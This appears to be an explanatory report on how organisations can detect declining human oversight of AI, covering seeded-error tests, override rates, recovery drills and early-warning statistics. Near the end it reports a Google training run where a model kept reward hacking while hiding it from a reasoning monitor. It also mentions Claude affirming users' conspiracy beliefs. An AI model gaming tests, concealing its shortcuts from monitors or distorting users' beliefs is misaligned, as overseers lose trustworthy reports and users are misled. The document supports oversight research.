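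The Navy could restart because it had a published textbook and people who still knew the subject. ExecutiveGov quotes an instructor, Captain Timothy Tisch, who offered the Academy his own teaching materials. The Navy could also wait because GPS still worked. The National Nuclear Security Administration was in a much worse position with Fogbank, because it had few records of the process and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had left.

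It is less clear how much of the skill returned. The new course included only three hours on navigating by the stars, though nearly 600 students a year also encountered it on summer training voyages. None of these accounts reports a test of whether graduates could navigate a ship home without GPS.

### How a skill differs from a species

The comparison with extinction debt is too pessimistic about the final stage of a loss. Even a detailed description can't bring back a species once its last member dies, but people can relearn a lost skill from books, recordings and old case files, or from another country that kept it. If all of those are gone, they can sometimes work the skill out again, because somebody did so before.

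People who want nuclear disarmament want it to be hard to reverse. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) accepts that a state willing to spend any amount of time and money could probably rebuild its weapons. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on both a state's capacity to reverse its decision and its intention to do so. Protecting human oversight of AI has the opposite aim, which is to keep rebuilding quick and cheap. But an institution must also intend to rebuild, and a company with excellent manuals may never open them if AI does the work better.

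In other respects skills are more fragile than species. A meadow flower left alone on good land keeps producing seedlings, but people don't train successors unless somebody pays them to. Skills can also disappear from a profession that hasn't lost any employees, while a species survives as long as any of its members are alive.

By the time people rebuild a lost skill, the skill they need may also have changed. If a hospital retrained its radiologists on scans and reports from 2018, they could again find bleeds unaided, which would be enough to keep the department running if the software failed. But to catch the newest software's mistakes, they might need skills that nobody had in 2018, so the old files wouldn't teach them.

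## Which indicators would reveal a loss before it is visible?

Retraining takes months or years, so a hospital needs to learn that its radiologists are missing more errors well before a patient dies. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Deaths from missed bleeds are a lagging indicator of oversight capacity, while a profession's replacement ratio is a leading one because it drops in the same year that employers cut hiring. Most other candidates change between those two, and all of them can mislead.

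### Drills without AI

The most direct test is to switch the AI off and give people cases with known answers. Researchers have tested endoscopists, students and pilots in roughly this way. Unassisted performance can fall long before any harm occurs, because the AI usually still catches most problems. But this test gives a later warning than the replacement ratio, because scores drop only after a skill has weakened.

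People can score low because they made less effort or hadn't warmed up, even if they still have the skill. That is probably part of why people did worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A hospital could retest its low scorers after a morning's practice to see who needs retraining.

High scores can mislead too, because people may try harder than usual in a test. Some also use AI when they shouldn't, as in the pilots for Anthropic's programming trial, so a drill needs computers that can't access AI.

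An average can also hide low scores among people who never learned the skill. If 80 veterans catch 90% of bleeds and 20 newcomers catch 60%, the department's average is 84%. It falls to 75% once newcomers make up half the staff, even though nobody's skill has changed. Reporting newcomers' scores separately would have revealed the problem before the average fell.

Even a perfect drill measures only how well people do the work themselves. Testing how well they check an AI system's work requires giving them AI work that contains errors.

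### What airports learned from fake bombs

A seeded-error test plants known mistakes in routine work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports have tested security screeners this way for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software the FAA was introducing in American airports. The software could add a fake threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or show an image of a bag that didn't exist. It recorded each screener's responses and stored the results for collection every three months.

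The best evidence on whether such tests work comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. About 3 bags in 100 contained one. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these. Screeners who did better on the fakes also found more of the real items. A score one standard deviation above average went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

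But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items. A screener who spots 90% of fakes will probably miss more than 10% of real threats, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many threats get through.

Judging one screener reliably takes many fake threat images. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 of them before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck, and 357 before 90% did. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences, such as the extra training that EU rules require for low scorers. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advised airports to pool their data to get a large enough sample.

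Scores rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the fake images, since the airport only had to replace a small part of its image library each year and reported replacing at least 10%. Screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the programme. The software also gave no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%.

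Planting errors to test reviewers may also make them more careful. People often overlook things they rarely see, and seeing planted errors regularly can keep them alert. This is good for security, but a hospital that plants errors in one department shouldn't assume that reviewers in its other departments are equally careful.

### Planting errors in AI's work

A hospital could test its reviewers by planting errors in AI-written reports, as long as it corrects any missed errors before they can affect a patient. It should delete information as well as insert mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions.

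Human reviewers may catch few errors to begin with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did roughly as badly on omissions as on factual mistakes.

The main weakness is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak doesn't know how the 100 errors compare with those in real papers. A hospital can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that its AI system has actually made, and by adding new ones whenever it changes the system. It also needs to know how much of the AI's output its staff review, because the catch rate can be high even if most of the output never reaches a reviewer.

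### How many seeded errors does a team need?

Suppose a team used to catch 80% of seeded errors and now catches 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, it needs the following number of seeded errors in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller falls take many more seeded errors to detect. A fall from 80% to 75% would take almost 1,100 in each period. The formula also assumes that the errors are equally difficult in both periods.

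Suppose five reviewers check 1,000 AI outputs a week between them. If their manager seeds 30 errors a week, about the same rate as at the airport, the team will see 290 seeded errors in about ten weeks. Each reviewer sees only six a week, so one reviewer would need about 48 weeks to see 290. The manager can test the team every quarter, but a quarterly ranking of the five reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

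At the same rate, a team that reviews 60 long documents a week would see fewer than two seeded errors a week, so each period would have to last about three years. With only 30 errors in each period, the team would detect a fall from 80% to 70% only about one time in seven.

Such a team could pool its results with similar teams or hold special sessions with many seeded errors. It could also settle for detecting a larger fall. About 80 seeded errors in each period are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 60%, but by then twice as many errors are getting through.

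### Override rates and review times

Software often already records how often reviewers overrule an AI system and how long they spend on each decision. Both measures take almost no extra work to collect and could change within weeks of a reviewer becoming careless, but they are easy to misread.

The table shows a reviewer who sees 1,000 AI outputs a month and overrides every error she notices, but no correct outputs.

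| Situation | Wrong outputs | Share she catches | Overrides | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| The AI improves | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| She stops looking carefully | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| She stops looking carefully and the AI gets worse | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |

If overrides fall from 80 to 40, the number of missed errors may have halved or tripled. A steady override rate isn't reassuring either. In the bottom row, she overrides the AI as often as she did at the start but misses six times as many errors. She has full authority to overrule the AI in every row, so RAND's count of who can decide wouldn't change.

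A seeded-error test can separate these cases. If the reviewer makes 40 overrides and catches 80% of seeded errors, the AI probably made about 50 errors (40 ÷ 0.8). If she catches 40%, it probably made about 100. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Shorter reviews can be a sensible response to better AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking one line of a financial document takes three minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of documents contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). If the error rate falls from 6% to 3%, a reviewer who stops checking every line saves time overall. But she needs to know the error rate, and she can't learn it if nobody does full checks any more. The calculation is also very different if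 an error can kill someone.

A more useful number is the share of approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the material. A 600-word report takes most people more than two minutes to read, so an approval after ten seconds is hard to defend. This measure catches only the most careless reviews, since a reviewer can leave a report open without reading it.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring how people respond to AI agents as well as what the agents do. It concludes, partly from 14 expert interviews, that as agents prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The experts' agreement makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how common the change is or how fast it happens. An organisation could find out by tracking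 its reviewers' habits from the day it introduces an agent.

### How long does it take to resume work?

Another test is to switch the AI off during normal work and measure how long staff take to return to their usual output and accuracy. Suppose a claims office handles 1,000 cases a day with AI. On the first day without it, staff handle 400, and they improve by 100 a day until they reach 1,000 on day seven. By then they have a backlog of 2,100 cases. If they stop improving at 700 a day, the backlog grows until the office switches the AI back on.

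Recovery time can reveal problems that an individual skills test misses, such as lost passwords, missing forms or too few staff. Measuring it in a drill would also show how a team performs before it faces a real outage. But the time can be misleadingly short if managers announce the drill in advance and bring in extra people. Speed may also return before quality, as it did for the medical students who relearned microsurgery, so an office should check the accuracy of the work too.

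Most of the evidence so far comes from accidents and policy changes, such as the outages at the customer support company and Italy's block on ChatGPT. Planned drills would be more informative because an organisation could repeat them under the same conditions.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders need access to a company's systems and records to test whether its oversight is weakening. Losing that access is therefore an early warning that the evidence about oversight may become less reliable, though it doesn't show that anyone's skills have declined.

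A company could admit more evaluators each year while redacting more of what matters, so counting evaluators isn't enough. It would be more useful to record how many of the evaluators' requests the company refused, how much of their evidence it redacted, how old the findings were when they were published, and whether the evaluators could repeat last year's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to embedded assessors, so they could publish these figures with each assessment. A rise in redactions would still need interpretation, because a company may have more information that would be dangerous to release.

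| Indicator | Leading or lagging? | How it misleads | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement ratio | Leading, sometimes by more than a decade | The profession may need fewer people | Economists can estimate it from payroll data |
| Performance without AI | Leading for harm, but lags behind lost practice | Low effort can look like lost skill | Researchers studying doctors and pilots |
| Seeded errors caught | Leading for harm | Planted errors may be easier than real ones | Airports |
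| Time to resume work | Leading for a failure during an outage | Speed can recover before quality | Mostly researchers studying unplanned outages |
| Review time | Leading, but ambiguous | Better AI may need less checking | Organisations can take it from existing logs |
| Override rate | Leading, but ambiguous | It depends on the AI's errors as well as the reviewer's care | Breast-screening researchers have counted overrides |
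| Outside evaluators' access | Leading, but indirect | More access to minor material can hide less access to important material | METR discloses limits on its assessments |
| Accidents and reported incidents | Lagging | Good AI or good luck can keep them rare | Regulators |

### Could slower recovery warn of a tipping point?

Some ecologists think critical slowing down can reveal an approaching collapse. The term means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. The system is like a ball in a bowl. When the bowl is deep, the ball rolls back quickly after a small push, but it takes longer to return as the bowl gets shallower. If the bowl flattens out completely, a small push can send the ball somewhere else for good.

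Researchers often look for slowing recovery in a system's ordinary fluctuations, without disturbing it. For example, staff absences and other small shocks might keep pushing a team's catch rate away from its usual level. If half of each deviation remains a week later, the correlation between one week's deviation and the next is 0.5. If 90% remains, the correlation is 0.9. The variance, which is proportional to 1/(1 − r²) for a correlation of r, is then about four times as large, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Rising correlation and rising variance are therefore the standard warning signals.

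Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued influentially in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that such signals may appear in many kinds of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. This was attractive because a manager might notice danger without understanding exactly how the system worked. They also acknowledged that predicting a tipping point is extremely difficult. They suggest, in a passage quoted by Kloor (2009) in *Just Before Collapse*, that people may find the thresholds in systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly, such as lakes. That method is not yet available for AI oversight, because nobody has watched it collapse repeatedly.

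False alarms are the biggest problem. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares some of the research to a mistake made in court. A prosecutor showed that an innocent person was very unlikely to match a description, and the jury took that small probability as the chance that the defendant was innocent. Researchers can make a similar mistake if they study only systems that collapsed, find a signal before most of the collapses, and conclude that a collapse usually follows the signal.

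Suppose 50 of 1,000 radiology departments are heading for a collapse in skill, and a warning signal appears in 80% of those departments and 20% of the healthy ones. That gives 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms, so a department with the signal has only a 17% chance of heading for a collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) finds that telling real warnings from false ones can be hard even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

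*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) points out that some systems always produce early warning signals although they have no tipping point. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that others collapse without warning, because a large shock can push a system past its tipping point before its recovery slows, or conditions can change faster than the system can follow. In a few models, recovery even gets faster before a transition. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) notes that in non-biological systems, the strength of the signals depends partly on how fast the transition happens. Organisations sometimes adopt AI within months, which might leave too little time for a signal to develop.

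Critical slowing down has a mixed record at best as an early warning in practice. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial markets, found no slowing down before crashes. Prices became more variable before every known crash, but they also did so seven times when no crash followed. In November 2026, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* reported another failure, in honey bee colonies.

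Oversight data would be harder to use than most. If a team sees 30 seeded errors a week and catches 80% on average, chance typically moves its weekly score by about seven percentage points. Even without this noise, two successive years of weekly scores would usually be too little data to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. The models that predict a tipping point in human skill also still lack good evidence.

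An organisation can use the recovery time from a drill even without this theory. If a team needed two days to resume normal work last year and five days this year, it has become more dependent on AI, whether or not a tipping point is ahead.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment directly in how people use AI. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

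One study of conversations with Claude looked for those that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act in ways that didn't reflect their values. In the most serious examples, Claude affirmed people's belief that a conspiracy was targeting them, or wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

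The problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in separate data from users who rated their conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't know why; Claude may have changed, but so may the mix of people who chose to give ratings. Randomly sampling and classifying conversations in the same way each year would give a much better measure of the trend.

These figures measure the potential for harm in a conversation, so they are weak evidence about oversight capacity. Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguish that potential from losing a skill. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. That is reasonable for a driver, but a ship's navigator who must take over when GPS fails needs the skill. The classifier is also fairly coarse. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale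 of only four levels.

People rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more positively than average. A company that used customer satisfaction to check whether people were still in control could therefore get better scores as the problem grew.

A company could adapt the method to its own reviewers. For example, it could count how often they question an agent's plan, ask for evidence or approve work without comment. It would still need to plant errors in the work to find out whether fewer questions meant that reviewers were missing more.

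### Adoption is not the same as dependence

A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers metrics of AI's influence on important functions in the economy, culture and society, along with related news. It cites gradual disempowerment as the reason for tracking this influence.

The usual objection to usage metrics is that heavy use of AI can either strengthen or weaken people's control. Two hospitals that use AI on every scan would both have an adoption rate of 100%, even if radiologists at one catch most of its mistakes and can work without it, while those at the other approve whatever it suggests. Similarly, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether programmers have lost control of their software or are building things they couldn't have built before.

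Adoption figures are still useful for deciding where to test. If AI's share of a government agency's decisions jumps from 5% to 60%, that agency should probably run a drill before an agency that barely uses AI does. A dashboard could also publish drill results next to its adoption figures. A function with high adoption and slowing recovery would deserve more concern than one that people could still take over within hours.

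### When people or models learn to pass the test

An indicator often stops working once somebody has a reason to improve it. A small training run at Google recently showed how this can happen with an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing an automatic test without solving the problem. In the Google run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too.

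*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report Google published in October 2026. Language that openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less common, but solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

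In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

People also respond to pressure. Staff can meet a manager's minimum review time by leaving documents open, and can meet a demand for more overrides by changing trivial wording. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many fake threats they spot, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

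Organisations can protect an indicator by ensuring that some of the evidence behind it doesn't affect anyone's pay. Airports already do this by also sending people through security with real prohibited items. A hospital could use two sets of seeded errors, one for feedback and training and one that only an independent auditor sees. If scores rise on the first set but not on the auditor's, staff have probably learned to recognise the test.

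### A minimal monitoring set

An organisation doesn't need every indicator. The four below cover the skill of checking, the skill of working alone, the ability to carry on without AI, and the supply of future reviewers.

| What to measure | Baseline to record now | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught each quarter, and correct outputs wrongly rejected | One quarter's results, plus a secret set of errors for later tests | A catch rate six points below the baseline |
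| Performance without AI each year, with newcomers reported separately | Scores of people who worked before the AI arrived, especially those close to retirement | Newcomers score below the minimum for working alone |
| Time to resume normal work without AI, twice a year | Speed, accuracy and backlog in the first drill | Recovery takes more than half the time the organisation could wait |
| Replacement ratio each year | Numbers of entrants and leavers, and expected retirement dates | A ratio below 1 for two years, unless managers have shown that they need fewer reviewers |

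Review times and override rates are worth keeping because they take little effort to collect. A sudden change in either should lead to an extra seeded-error test, but managers shouldn't set targets for them. An AI developer should also let outside evaluators repeat the seeded-error test every year and publish the catch rate.

The six-point trigger suits the team of five, which sees about 390 seeded errors a quarter. It detects a true ten-point fall about 90% of the time and gives a false alarm in roughly 2% of quarters. A ten-point trigger would miss the same fall about half the time, because chance puts half of all results above the true rate. A smaller team needs a larger trigger or a longer period.

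The trigger must also leave enough time to repair the damage. Suppose the lowest acceptable catch rate is 65%, scores are falling by three points a year, and it takes six months to notice the problem and a year to retrain people. Scores will fall by another 4.5 points before retraining is complete, so the team has to act at 69.5% or above. A trigger of 74%, six points below a baseline of 80%, is early enough. If scores were falling by ten points a year, the team would have to act at 80%, before the test had shown any decline. In that case the team should keep up regular practice from the start instead of waiting for a warning.

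A large baseline reduces the number of seeded errors needed in later tests. If the team records 1,000 at the start, about 190 in a later period are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, compared with 290 in each period if both are the same size. Organisations about to introduce AI have the best opportunity to record a large baseline, because everyone there still works without it and can be tested.

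Each result should be compared with the original baseline as well as last year's figure. If a team's catch rate falls by three points a year, a rule that flags six-point drops from the previous year would never trigger, even after the team had lost 30 points. The same rule applied to the original baseline would trigger in two years.

Managers should decide in advance how to respond when scores reach the trigger. They might give each reviewer less work, bring back regular days without AI, or stop using the AI for high-risk cases until scores recover. If they later want to lower the baseline or change the trigger, they should need approval from someone outside the team and have to record the reason, so that their successors can see that the standard used to be higher.
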